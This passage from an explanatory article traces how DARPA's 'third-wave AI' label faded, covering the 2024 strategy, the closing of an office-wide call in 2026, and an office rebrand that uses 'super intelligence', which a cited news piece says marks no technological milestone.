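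DARPA rarely describes AI in terms of waves any more. It has marked the AI Next page as complete and no longer maintains it. The term survived longest in work on software security. The 2024 strategy and the office-wide call that DARPA issued in November 2025 both propose using formal methods and "third-wave AI" to make software easier to understand and repair, with guarantees of correctness. Guarantees were not part of Launchbury's definition, so by then the label seems to have meant little more than advanced AI. In June 2026 DARPA closed that call (*Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide*, 2026) and replaced it with one from the renamed office.

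DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*, the renamed office's web page, does not mention waves. On it, the office promises to provide "trustworthy, understandable SI to warfighters", where SI means "super intelligence". In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not mean that anything like a third wave has arrived. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the change marks no technological milestone, and that researchers normally use "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human-level general intelligence.
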